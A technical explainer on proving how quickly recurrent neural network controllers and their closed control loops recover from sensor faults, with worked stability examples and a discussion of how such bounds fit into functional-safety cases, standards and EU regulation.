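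Some theoretical results also concern typical behaviour instead of the worst case. Research from 2026 on "backward coherence" examined how well a second, trained function could reconstruct each hidden state from the next one. If the network is contracting and the total reconstruction drift is finite, the hidden state settles with probability 1. In simulations, networks trained for backward coherence settled 28% to 44% earlier than an ordinary recurrent network.

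Settling with probability 1 is weaker than a data-independent bound in two ways. It allows input sequences on which the state never settles, as long as their total probability is zero. It also allows each run to take any finite time, so no single deadline has to cover all runs. For example, ten thousand runs might all settle within a second, and the next might take an hour. A designer could use such training to improve typical recovery, but would still need a worst-case proof to set a deadline.

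## From the controller alone to the closed loop

The recovery-time theorem applies from a step t₀ after which the disturbed inputs equal the undisturbed ones. A closed loop may have no such step. Suppose a tenth of a second of false velocity readings makes the quadrotor controller tilt the aircraft. When the sensor works again, it correctly measures the tilted aircraft's motion, which differs from that of an aircraft that never had the fault. The controller therefore still receives different inputs, and its next commands alter the later readings too.

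Knight wrote in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications* (2008) that using a recurrent network for control requires guarantees about both the network's behaviour and its interaction with the plant. The LSTM theorem covers only the network. Yoshihara and colleagues do not establish how long a whole loop takes to recover, and their two-tank LSTM only predicted the water levels and did not control them.

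The same gap appears in *BoBDeLaN*, which concerns a robot arm that picks up objects of unknown weight. A recurrent network summarises recent measurements, and model predictive control (MPC) uses the summary to choose the joint torques. The paper proves that the network forgets its starting state for a given sequence of measurements, and it bounds how much disturbed measurements can change the predicted torques along a fixed motion. In operation, however, changing the torques changes the motion, and the paper claims no guarantee of closed-loop stability or tracking.

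One can still define a recovery time for the loop by treating the plant as part of the state. If one copy of the whole loop has the fault and another does not, then once the fault ends, both receive the same outside inputs, such as wind and the pilot's commands, and differ only in the states of the controller and the plant. The loop's recovery time is how long the combined controller and plant states of the two copies take to converge.

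Bounding it requires a limit on how far apart the two plants can be when the fault ends, and that limit usually depends on the fault's length. An LSTM's memory cannot leave its invariant box however long the fault lasts, but an aircraft that accelerates in the wrong direction for a second ends up further off course than one that does so for a tenth of a second.

### A loop of two numbers

Take the one-unit controller with a weight of 0.9 and connect it to a plant whose state is also a single number, p:

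h(t+1) = tanh(0.9 h(t) + b p(t))

p(t+1) = 0.8 p(t) + c h(t)

The number b sets how strongly the plant affects the controller, and c how strongly the controller affects the plant. Let d_h and d_p be the sizes of the differences between two runs. Since tanh cannot increase a difference,

d_h(t+1) ≤ 0.9 d_h(t) + |b| d_p(t)

d_p(t+1) ≤ |c| d_h(t) + 0.8 d_p(t).

The comparison matrix of the loop therefore has rows (0.9, |b|) and (|c|, 0.8). If b and c are zero, the controller's difference shrinks a thousandfold in 66 steps and the plant's in 31. If both are 0.1, the spectral radius is 0.962 and the same reduction takes 178 steps, because each part, though itself unchanged, now passes some of its difference to the other. The longer time is not only a result of conservative bounding, since tanh is nearly linear near zero and some small differences really do shrink this slowly when b and c are both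 positive.

| Size of each coupling | Spectral radius | Steps for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 0.921 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 0.962 | 178 |
| 0.13 | 0.989 | 642 |
| 0.173 | 1.030 | no bound |

To find where the bound disappears, note that the eigenvalues λ of the comparison matrix satisfy

(λ − 0.9)(λ − 0.8) = |bc|.

The left-hand side is zero at λ = 0.9 and increases from there. The larger eigenvalue, which is also the spectral radius because the matrix has no negative entries, is therefore below 1 exactly when the left-hand side at λ = 1 is greater than |bc|:

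(1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.8) > |bc|.

This is a small-gain condition. If the plant's difference stayed at 1, the controller's would build up to at most |b|/(1 − 0.9). If the controller's difference stayed at 1, the plant's would build up to at most |c|/(1 − 0.8). The condition requires the product of these two gains to be below 1, so that an error shrinks with each pass around the loop. With couplings of 0.1, the gains are 1 and 0.5, and their product of 0.5 meets the condition. With couplings of 0.173, the gains are 1.73 and 0.865, and their product of about 1.5 fails it.

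The controller's own contraction rate matters in the closed loop because the condition permits stronger coupling when the controller forgets faster. Raising the controller's weight from 0.9 to 0.99, which slows forgetting, reduces the largest permitted product of couplings from 0.02 to 0.002.

For loops with more parts, *Stability and learning of networked systems with application to physics-informed neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) collects the gains between the parts in a matrix Γ and proves that the whole system is δISS if the spectral radius ρ(Γ) is below 1. A chain of stable parts with no loop always passes because its Γ has a spectral radius of zero. The paper also gives a simpler but stricter test, which requires each row of Γ to add up to less than 1. The two-number loop with couplings of 0.1 fails this test because one of its gains is already 1.

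### What the signs change

A loop that fails the small-gain condition may or may not forget its starting state. With b = c = 0.173, the two-number loop does not, even though the controller and the plant would each forget if disconnected from the other. The loop has two stable resting states, with h near 0.37 and −0.37, so a run that starts with both numbers positive never converges with one that starts with both negative.

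Reversing the controller's effect on the plant, so that c = −0.173, makes the plant's response counteract the controller's error instead of reinforcing it. The comparison matrix stays the same because it contains only absolute values. But the signed matrix, with rows (0.9, 0.173) and (−0.173, 0.8), has a norm of 0.917. Since tanh cannot increase any difference, the ordinary norm test proves that the loop contracts. Differences shrink a thousandfold in at most 81 steps.

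Engineers usually design feedback to oppose errors, so a test that ignores signs leaves out much of its effect. The test also excludes every plant that is unstable without a controller. If the plant's factor were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the term 1 − 1.2 would be negative and no coupling could satisfy the condition. A proof for such plants has to use more information about how the controller and the plant interact.

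### Model predictive control with an observer

Many engineers use a recurrent network as a model of the plant and let MPC choose the commands. MPC starts its predictions from the model's current state. As Boca de Giuli and colleagues note, this state usually has no physical meaning, so no sensor can measure it, and an observer has to estimate it from the commands and the measurements.

Forgetting is directly useful here. Suppose that the plant behaves exactly like the network, so that the two are runs of the same system. The software can give the network every command it sends to the plant, so both receive the same inputs. If the network forgets its starting state, its state approaches the plant's, and the convergence bound limits how long this takes. Practical observers also correct the estimate using the difference between the measured and predicted outputs.

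Terzi and colleagues derived the δISS condition for LSTMs and used it to design an observer and an MPC scheme with a closed-loop guarantee. Boca de Giuli and colleagues applied the same approach to a simulated chemical plant with three reactors and three distillation columns. They modelled each unit with its own small recurrent network and connected the networks as the plant's pipes connect the units. Two recycle streams create loops, so the stability of each network was not enough, and the researchers enforced a condition on Γ during training.

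Their MPC scheme guarantees that the optimisation has a solution at every step and that the plant model converges to its set point, but not how long convergence takes. Proofs of this kind usually show that the objective value of the best plan keeps falling until the system reaches the set point, which rules out a permanent error but does not bound the time needed. The observer does have an exponential convergence rate, so an engineer could calculate when its estimate becomes accurate, but not when the plant recovers.

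The guarantee also assumes that the model behaves exactly like the plant. In the chemical example, the simulated plant had 120 state variables and the model had 18. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the model scored 82.4% on average over five training runs, compared with 67.5% for a single network that did not follow the plant's layout. The proof does not account for the model's remaining error.

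### A separation principle with an explicit time

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem that gives a forgetting time for the whole closed loop. The controller combines an observer, which holds an estimate ξ of the plant's state x, with a control law K, which computes the command from ξ. This is a recurrent controller whose hidden state is ξ.

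The theorem is for continuous time and has four assumptions:

- If the control law received the true state, the plant would contract at a rate c_K towards a resting state x*.
- The command changes by at most ℓ_K times the change in the estimate, and the plant's rate of motion by at most ℓ_u times the change in the command.
- An observer that starts with the true state continues to follow it exactly.
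- The observer contracts at a rate c_O for any commands and measurements.

The proof first shows that the estimate becomes accurate. By the third assumption, the true state x(t) solves the observer's own equation, with the commands and measurements that occur in the loop. The estimate ξ(t) solves the same equation with the same commands and measurements, but from a different starting point. The two solutions therefore have identical inputs, even though the loop itself produces those inputs, and contraction brings them together:

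‖ξ(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ E exp(−c_O t),

where E is the initial estimation error.

The plant receives the command K(ξ) instead of K(x), and the difference disturbs its motion by at most ℓ_u ℓ_K times the estimation error. Adding up the effect of this fading disturbance gives

‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ D exp(−c_K t) + ℓ_u ℓ_K E (exp(−c_O t) − exp(−c_K t)) / (c_K − c_O),

where D is the plant's initial distance from rest. (When the two rates are equal, the last fraction becomes t exp(−c_K t).)

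Suppose D = E = 1, ℓ_u ℓ_K = 2 and c_K = 1 per second. With a perfect estimate, the plant comes within 0.01 of rest after 4.6 seconds. With an initial estimation error of 1 and an observer rate of 5 per second, this takes only slightly longer, at most 5.0 seconds. If the observer's rate is 0.5 per second, the limit rises to 12.0 seconds, so a slow observer can account for most of the recovery time.

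The plant may be unstable without control, and the combined loop does not have to be contracting. The main difficulty is that the third assumption requires an exact model of the plant. Gokhale and colleagues also derive error bounds for a controller designed with a slightly wrong model parameter. Their basic result concerns the return to a fixed resting state. Control software that runs in discrete steps needs a discrete-time version of the result.

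A trained controller is not usually divided into an observer and a control law. Eschmann and colleagues' quadrotor controller appears to estimate the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio in its hidden state, but a good linear fit to one quantity does not make that state an observer in the theorem's sense. An engineer who wants to use the theorem would probably have to build the controller as an observer and a control law from the start.

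### Guarantees within a region

Some loops cannot have a guarantee for every starting state. Suppose a plant follows p(t+1) = 1.2 p(t) + u(t), and its motor limits the command u to values between −1 and 1. If p is above 5, it keeps growing even under the strongest opposing command, u = −1, so any guarantee for this plant has to exclude those states.

La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025) show in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* how to find a region in which a loop is safe. In their main setting, a recurrent network models the plant and a linear feedback law computes the command. They search for a matrix S such that V(x) = xᵀS⁻¹x decreases at every step while the state x is inside the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1. A run that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there and converges exponentially to the resting state.

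They do not state a recovery time, but a small change to their matrix inequalities gives one. Replacing the upper-left block S with γ²S ensures that each step multiplies V by at most γ². Because the original inequalities are strict, some γ below 1 always works. After k steps, the state is at most γᵏ√λ_max(S) from rest, where λ_max(S) is the largest eigenvalue of S. An engineer can solve for k as before.

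La Bella and colleagues tested their conditions on a simulated process that neutralises acidity, using a three-unit echo state network as the model. Of their two regional conditions, one produced larger regions but ran into numerical problems with more than three units, while the other also worked for the larger networks they tried, of up to 50 units. With both, stronger suppression of disturbances meant a smaller guaranteed region.

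The size of the region matters as much as the rate when the loop must recover from a fault. An engineer must show that the fault cannot push the loop out of the ellipsoid before the sensors work again. If it can, the guarantee no longer applies when recovery should begin.

### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis can help with this, because it encloses every state that a loop could reach from a given set of starting states. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses boxes to enclose these states. It combines limits on the network's output with limits on the plant's motion to compute a new box for each time step, allowing for all permitted disturbances.

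An engineer can use the boxes to find a recovery time, which is the first step from which the output range stays narrower than the tolerance. One way to prove that it stays narrower is to keep computing boxes until one lies inside an earlier box, because the same sequence of boxes then covers all later steps.

The boxes tend to be too large because a box leaves out how one variable depends on another. In the two-number loop, the simplest calculation of this kind multiplies the box's widths by the comparison matrix. With couplings of 0.173 and −0.173, the box can therefore grow by about 3% per step even though the loop contracts.

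Splitting a box into smaller ones reduces the excess but takes more computing. Harapanahalli and colleagues estimate how fast each box is contracting or expanding early in each control interval. Their algorithm uses this rate to predict the box's width at the end of the interval, and splits the box only if the predicted width exceeds a set limit. On one benchmark, they report 33% better accuracy in a quarter of the time of leading splitting algorithms.

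That controller was a feedforward network, which has no hidden state. For a recurrent controller, the box has to include the hidden state as well as the plant's state. The quadrotor controller would add 16 dimensions, and halving the box along each of them would produce 65,536 smaller boxes.

### Controllers that make the loop stable by construction

Another approach restricts training to controllers that already have a closed-loop guarantee. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) does this with the 1970s Youla parameterisation, which describes all stabilising linear controllers for a linear plant in terms of one stable system, Q. The paper uses a recurrent equilibrium network as Q because the network is contracting whatever values training gives its weights.

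The designer starts with a simple controller that already stabilises the plant and an observer that predicts each measurement. The network receives only the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, and adds a correction to the controller's command.

For a linear plant, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) with measurement y = C x, the controller is

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − C x̂(t))

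u(t) = −K x̂(t) + Q(y − C x̂),

where x̂ is the estimate and K and L are fixed matrices. Subtracting the estimate from the true state removes the command:

x(t+1) − x̂(t+1) = (A − LC)(x(t) − x̂(t)).

The network's corrections therefore cannot affect its own later inputs. An error can pass from the estimate to the network and from the network to the plant, but not back. In the two-number loop, this sets b to zero, which satisfies the small-gain condition for any value of c. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold reduction then takes 69 steps instead of 178.

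*Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) proves that every contracting Q with limited gain from input to output produces a contracting loop. It also proves the converse, that any controller that produces such a loop, with limited gain from disturbances, has this form with a suitable Q. The requirement to forget therefore applies to Q, not to the complete controller. The paper does not state a recovery time, but an engineer could calculate one from the rates of the observer, the network and the base controller, in the same way as for an LSTM with several layers.

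The method was tested on a simulated cart balancing a pole that falls over without control. Over ten training runs for each design, the method reached the lowest control cost in the fewest passes. An LSTM used in place of Q reached a similar cost more slowly and without a guarantee. With 140 units, each pass took 0.18 seconds, compared with 36.76 seconds for an earlier method that had to move the weights back into a safe set during training. These results measure control cost and training time, not recovery from faults.

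The guarantee becomes weaker when the plant is nonlinear, the sensors measure only part of its state, and unknown disturbances act on it. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, give a small example in which contraction fails. With the reference signal set to zero, it is

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t)

x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t)

u(t) = min(2.5 − 5(x(t) − x̂(t)), 0).

The plant and the observer each contract, and Q has no memory. But with a constant disturbance w = 2, a run that starts at x = 0 and x̂ = −1 settles near x = −1.44, while a run that starts at x = −1 and x̂ = 0 eventually cycles through values near 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. Subtracting the second equation from the first still cancels the command, but it leaves the term 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂|. This term depends on where earlier commands have moved the plant, so the network's output affects its later inputs.

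For such plants, Barbara and colleagues prove a weaker property they call d-tube contraction. The difference between two runs is at most a term that fades exponentially plus a constant times the largest disturbance. This gives a recovery time only if the tolerance is larger than the disturbance term. If that term is 0.005, for example, the bound can give a time for the difference to fall below 0.01 but not below 0.001. The designer can restore full contraction by limiting how strongly Q responds to its input, so that a small-gain condition holds, but this narrows the choice of controllers.

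| Approach | Main assumptions | Does it give a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-gain condition | Controller and plant each forget, and their coupling is weak | Yes |
| MPC with an observer | The model is accurate and δISS | For the estimate only |
| Separation principle (Gokhale and colleagues) | Exact plant model, contracting observer, suitable control law | Yes, in continuous time |
| Regional conditions (La Bella and colleagues) | The loop starts inside a computed region | Not stated, but an engineer can derive one |
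| Reachability (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | Known ranges for starting states and disturbances | Yes, if the boxes become and stay small enough |
| Youla design, linear plant (Wang and colleagues) | Exact plant model | Not stated, but an engineer can derive one |
| Youla design, nonlinear plant with disturbances (Barbara and colleagues) | Exact plant model apart from limited disturbances | Only for tolerances above a minimum |

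### Should the controller forget at all?

Some controllers work because they do not forget. Integral control, for example, adds up the difference between the set point r and the measured value p:

h(t+1) = h(t) + r − p(t)

u(t) = 0.01 h(t)

Two copies of this controller that receive the same readings but start from different values stay the same distance apart forever, so the controller has no convergence bound. Suppose it is connected to the plant p(t+1) = 0.8 p(t) + u(t) + q, where q is a constant disturbance such as a steady wind. The sum h can stop changing only when p equals r, so the controller removes the effect of the wind completely.

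The closed loop does forget its starting state. Its matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0.01, 0.8), both eigenvalues are 0.9, and an error in h falls to a thousandth of its size within 89 steps. This happens because an error in h moves the plant, and the changed readings then correct h. Feedback therefore makes recovery possible here, although it undermines the recovery theorem for the controller alone.

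A designer could force the controller to forget by replacing h(t) with 0.99 h(t) in the sum. An error in h would then shrink a thousandfold in 688 steps even without feedback from the plant, but one-sixth of the wind's effect would remain permanently.

A loop with exact integral control fails any test that requires each part to forget. In the small-gain condition, integral control makes the controller's factor 1, so the left-hand side is zero. La Bella and colleagues show that their global condition cannot hold with integral action either, because it requires the loop to be stable even when every network unit is on the flat part of its curve. Their regional conditions avoid this requirement, and their acidity example includes an integrator.

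One answer is to place the integrator outside the recurrent network. The network can then keep its convergence bound, and the long-term memory is a single number that software can limit or reset. The proof for the loop still has to include the integrator, which must be slow enough for the network to settle before the command changes much. In the example above, any gain between 0 and 0.2 keeps the loop stable. Gokhale and colleagues give a method for designing a slow integral controller around a contracting network that models the plant, and they tested it on a learned model of two water tanks.

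For some plants, moving the integrator does not help, because every linear controller that stabilises them is itself unstable. A small example is

y(t+1) = 2y(t) + u(t) − 1.5u(t−1).

Without control, y doubles at each step. If the commands grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, the last two terms cancel and the commands have no effect on y. Control engineers call 2 a pole of the plant and 1.5 a zero.

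To see why a stable controller cannot work, describe the controller by two polynomials, D and N, where D has leading coefficient 1 and its roots are the factors by which the controller's own errors grow or shrink. The corresponding factors for the loop are the roots of

φ(z) = z(z − 2)D(z) + (z − 1.5)N(z).

At z = 1.5 the second term vanishes, which leaves φ(1.5) = −0.75 D(1.5). If the controller is stable, D has no real root above 1, so D(1.5) is positive and φ(1.5) is negative. But φ(z) is positive for large z, so φ has a root above 1.5, and the loop is unstable.

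This is a case of the parity interlacing property. A stable controller can stabilise a linear plant with one input and one output exactly when an even number of real poles lies between each neighbouring pair of real zeros outside the range from −1 to 1. Infinity counts as one of these zeros if the plant responds with a delay. Here, one pole lies between 1.5 and infinity, so no stable linear controller can stabilise the plant. A contracting network with smooth units has the same limitation, because near a resting state of the loop it behaves like a stable linear controller.

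An unstable controller can control this plant very well:

u(t) = 6u(t−1) − 8y(t).

If two copies of this controller receive the same readings, the difference between their states grows sixfold at each step. In the loop, however, φ(z) is z³, so any difference between two runs is exactly zero after three steps. Wang and colleagues' converse theorem implies that this controller also has the Youla form with a contracting Q.

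The other option is therefore to certify the loop without requiring the controller to forget by itself. This permits integral control and covers plants that need an unstable controller, but the guarantee holds only while the feedback is working. If a sensor repeats its last reading for five steps, an error in this controller's memory grows 7,776-fold. The loop could still recover in three steps if the plant were perfectly linear, but the commands would probably exceed what any real motor can deliver. A contracting controller limits its own error during such a fault. If the plant needs a controller that is not contracting, the proof has to cover the fault as well as the recovery, with limits on how long the fault lasts and how far the plant can move during it.

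## Using a convergence bound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as proofs and test results, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claims. For a quadrotor, the main claim might be that a brief fault in one sensor never makes the aircraft hit anything. Engineers would divide this into smaller claims about how quickly the software detects the fault, what the controller does during and after it, and how the aircraft responds. A convergence bound supports the claim about the controller, under certain conditions.

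### The claim and its conditions

For the one-unit tanh controller with a weight of 0.9, the claim could read:

> The network runs with weight file 12 at one step every 10 milliseconds, and the software clips every input to the range −1 to 1. Once a disturbance ends and the inputs again match those of an undisturbed run, the output comes within 0.002 of the undisturbed output in at most 66 steps (0.66 seconds), and stays there as long as the inputs do match.

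Each condition needs evidence of its own.

| Condition | How it can fail | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | An update or a memory fault changes them | Regular checksums of the stored weights |
| Enforced input range | A broken sensor reports an extreme value | Verified clipping code in front of the network |
| Stated tolerance | An error of 0.002 is too large for the plant | Analysis of how the plant responds to such an error |
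| Known control period | An overloaded processor skips steps | Timing analysis and a timer that detects missed steps |
| Inputs back to normal | The fault continues, recurs or has already moved the plant | Sensor checks and analysis of the closed loop |

The input range does not affect this bound, but an LSTM's bound depends heavily on it. Skipped steps affect every network. If the processor misses one step in ten, 66 steps take about 0.73 seconds instead of 0.66.

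The last condition is easy to overlook when a controller receives its own previous command as an input, as the quadrotor controller does. After a fault, that command is still wrong, so the inputs have not returned to normal even if every sensor has. The proof therefore has to treat the previous command as part of the hidden state. Suppose the one-unit network also receives its previous output, with a weight of 0.2. This raises its total feedback on itself from 0.9 to 1.1, and it may never forget its starting state.

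### What the bound leaves unsupported

A controller can converge quickly and still be unsafe. If its output weights are all zero, it gives the same command regardless of its sensor readings, so its convergence time is zero. But if that command is full thrust, the aircraft climbs until its battery runs out.

The bound compares two runs of the same network, so it cannot show that either run is correct. If the undisturbed controller steers badly in a crosswind, it will steer just as badly after recovering from a fault. Evidence of correct steady behaviour has to come from elsewhere, such as flight tests or closed-loop analysis.

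The bound does not limit the peak deviation either, which was larger for the fastest-recovering two-tank network than for the baseline. An aircraft that tilts too far for a tenth of a second may hit something before its controller recovers. A safety case therefore also needs a limit on the peak, which the input term of δISS provides for faults of known size and length.

The claim above still holds if a sensor sticks at one value for an hour, but it gives no protection during that hour.

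### A time budget

The time available for recovery depends on the hazard. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). Safety mechanisms must detect and react to the fault within this interval. Texas Instruments, in a safety document for one of its microcontrollers, compares the FTTI to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard.

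Suppose a fault makes a quadrotor accelerate at 4 metres per second squared towards a wall 2 metres away. If nothing intervenes, it hits the wall after 1.0 second, which is the FTTI. If the aircraft can brake as hard as it accelerated, it must start braking within 0.71 seconds to avoid the wall, so the controller's commands must be correct by then. A controller that needs 0.66 seconds to recover would meet this limit only if the software could detect and correct the false readings within 0.05 seconds.

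Suppose the two-number loop from the previous section runs at 10 milliseconds per step, and the controller and plant together must recover within 1.0 second of the fault. The software takes 0.10 seconds to detect a false reading and replace it with a correct one, perhaps from a second sensor. Each bound in the table is for a thousandfold reduction in the difference between two runs.

| Bound used | Detection and replacement | Convergence | Total |
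|---|---|---|---|
| Controller only | 0.10 s | 0.66 s (66 steps) | 0.76 s |
| Loop, both couplings 0.1 | 0.10 s | 1.78 s (178 steps) | 1.88 s |
| Loop, both couplings 0.05 | 0.10 s | 0.84 s (84 steps) | 0.94 s |
| Loop, couplings 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.10 s | 0.70 s (70 steps) | 0.80 s |

The first row fits the budget, but it leaves out the plant. With both couplings at 0.1, the loop's bound exceeds 1.0 second even if detection is instant. A better proof would not help, because some small differences in that loop do shrink this slowly. The designer has to weaken the coupling or make the controller's response oppose the error, as in the last two rows.

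Slow detection uses up part of the time budget and gives the false readings longer to push the plant away from its normal path. In the slow loop, each doubling of the difference at the end of the fault adds at most 18 steps, or 0.18 seconds, to the time needed to reach a fixed tolerance.

The limit may be less certain than the bound. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify the FTTI and divide it up appropriately, but gives very little guidance on how to do so. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but currently judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. If the 1.0-second limit depends on such a judgement, a total of 0.94 seconds leaves little margin.

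For a closed loop with an LSTM, engineers would first need a proof that gives the time the system's state takes to reach its target. Yoshihara and colleagues suggest that a closer analysis of the closed-loop proof by Terzi and colleagues might give that time.

### What standards and the law require

ISO 26262 requires safety mechanisms to act in time, and a convergence bound can help an engineer show that they do. The definition of the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) does not depend on how the controller works. Yoshihara and colleagues propose making their bound a formal requirement, but the proposal is not binding.

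The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), includes examples of architectural and development measures for AI systems. An engineer could present a contracting network as an architectural measure and use the bound as evidence that it works.

For other industries, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers the properties, risk factors, methods and processes for three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods but does not set requirements.

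The British standards body BSI's case for a follow-up is that existing general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. That follow-up is ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 sets requirements for the same three uses, and engineers are to apply it together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

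The published scopes of TR 5469 and Part 1 of its successor do not mention convergence or recovery time, but they are general, and the full texts may cover either topic. An engineer should check the relevant document's clauses before citing it.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, summarised its approach for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September. It expects evidence to include robustness testing, performance monitoring, configuration control and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA does not mention convergence time in the summary, and uses "recovery" only to describe part of the human operator's role. A convergence bound could still contribute to the evidence on robustness, especially for abnormal inputs within the permitted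 range.

EASA gives detailed guidance in its *Concept Paper*. Issue 02, from March 2024, has 283 pages and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA released in June 2026 for a ten-week consultation, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. A recurrent controller that flies an aircraft with little or no human intervention would probably belong in the advanced automation category. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act.

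Article 15 of that Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It sets no time limit and does not mention convergence or recovery time. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The "feedback loops" in the article arise when a system keeps learning in use and its biased outputs influence its later inputs; they are not control loops.

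A company could offer a convergence bound as evidence of resilience under Article 15, but the article does not require one. Recovery time might gain a more formal role later, because the same article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these obligations. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

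Machinery and aviation products follow a different route. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 does not apply to it directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules about AI safety components.

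### Monitors and fallback controllers

A monitor is a separate program that checks the controller's commands or the plant's state. If it detects a problem, it hands control to a simpler controller that engineers understand well. This arrangement can deal with lasting faults and bad steady behaviour, which a convergence bound cannot. TR 5469 allows for it through conventional safety functions, and Article 15 does so through backup plans.

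Texas Instruments describes how to apply E-GAS, a layered monitoring concept from the car industry, to its microcontroller. The checks must run often enough for the chip to detect a fault, respond to it and enter a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI).

With a fallback controller, the 1.0-second budget has to cover only detection and the change of controller. The network can recover in the background afterwards, and engineers can use the bound to determine how long it needs. Meanwhile, it receives correct readings and the commands that the fallback controller sends. Its own output does not reach the plant and cannot affect its inputs, so the bound for the controller alone applies without any analysis of the loop. After 66 steps, the network's output is within 0.002 of what it would have been if the network had never received the false readings but had received the same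 inputs since.

This may be the best use for a controller-only bound. Engineers must show that the fallback controller can handle every state in which it might take over, and that the network can safely resume control from the states in which the fallback controller leaves the plant.

### Resets, limiters and finite memory

Resetting the hidden state to zero after a fault removes the corrupted values at once, but zero is usually wrong too, because an undisturbed controller would have a different state by then. For the one-unit network with a weight of 0.9, a reset reduces the largest possible error from 2 to 1. This shortens the bound for a tolerance of 0.002 from 66 steps to 59.

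If a network does not forget its starting state, a reset may not lead to recovery. The one-unit network with w = 1.5 has two resting states when its input is zero. A reset puts it exactly between them, and the next inputs determine which one it moves to, which may not be the one it was in before the fault.

Regular resets guarantee a limit on how long a network retains past inputs, whatever its weights. Suppose two copies of a network run side by side, each resetting every 100 steps, with the second copy's resets halfway between those of the first. The software always uses the copy that has run longer since its last reset. Its command then depends on at least 50 and at most 100 recent inputs, so the copy in use retains nothing of a false reading after 100 steps. This design doubles the computing, can make the command jump when the software changes copies, and loses any information more than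 100 steps old.

A finite-memory network avoids these jumps. It has no hidden state and receives a window of recent readings, such as the last 100. A false reading stops affecting the network once it leaves the window, so the recovery time is fixed in advance and needs no proof about the weights. However, the network must store and process the whole window. If the window also includes the controller's own past commands, old errors can still affect the network through them.

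Input limiters can make a burst less harmful. Clipping enforces the input range that an LSTM's bound needs, but it does not correct false readings within that range, and it can distort true ones outside it. A rate limiter, which restricts how fast a reading can change, reduces the effect of sudden spikes but has its own memory. If a ten-step burst drives the limited value away from a constant true reading, the value may need ten more steps to return. The bound on the network's recovery applies only after that, so the time budget must include those steps.

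Disturbance tests complement all these methods. Tests with the plant attached can reveal excessive peak deviations and errors in the fallback logic. They can also reveal errors in the proof or its implementation. If the network meets the conditions of the claim but takes longer than its bound to recover, the calculation or the code is wrong.

| Method | After a brief fault | During a lasting fault | Main cost |
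|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence bound | Limits recovery time under stated conditions | No guarantee | Limited memory |
| Reset after detection | Shortens recovery if the network forgets | No guarantee | Loss of useful memory |
| Regular resets or finite window | Fixes recovery time for any weights | No guarantee | More computing and limited memory |
| Input limiter | Reduces some deviations | Reduces some deviations | Distorts some true readings |
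| Monitor with fallback | Can take over during recovery | Can take over until repair | A second controller and its own safety evidence |

### When to recompute the bound

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, changes the weights, so engineers have to compute the bound again afterwards, as they do after retraining. With 8-bit weights between −1 and 1, rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. In a tanh network of 16 units, these changes can raise the norm of the weight matrix by up to 0.063. A norm of 0.9 could rise to 0.963, which would increase the bound on the time needed to shrink a difference in starting state a thousandfold from 66 steps to 182. The real increase in the norm is usually much smaller, and engineers can find it by computing the norm of the rounded matrix.

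Rounding also affects the hidden state at every step. Suppose it changes each new state of the one-unit network by at most r. Two runs may round in opposite directions, so with a contraction rate of γ,

d(t+1) ≤ γ d(t) + 2r.

The proof therefore cannot guarantee a distance below 2r/(1 − γ). If the network stores its state in 16 bits, r is about 0.000015 and this minimum is about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9. The bound for a tolerance of 0.002 rises only from 66 steps to 68. If the software approximates tanh with a table of stored values, r must also include the table's error.

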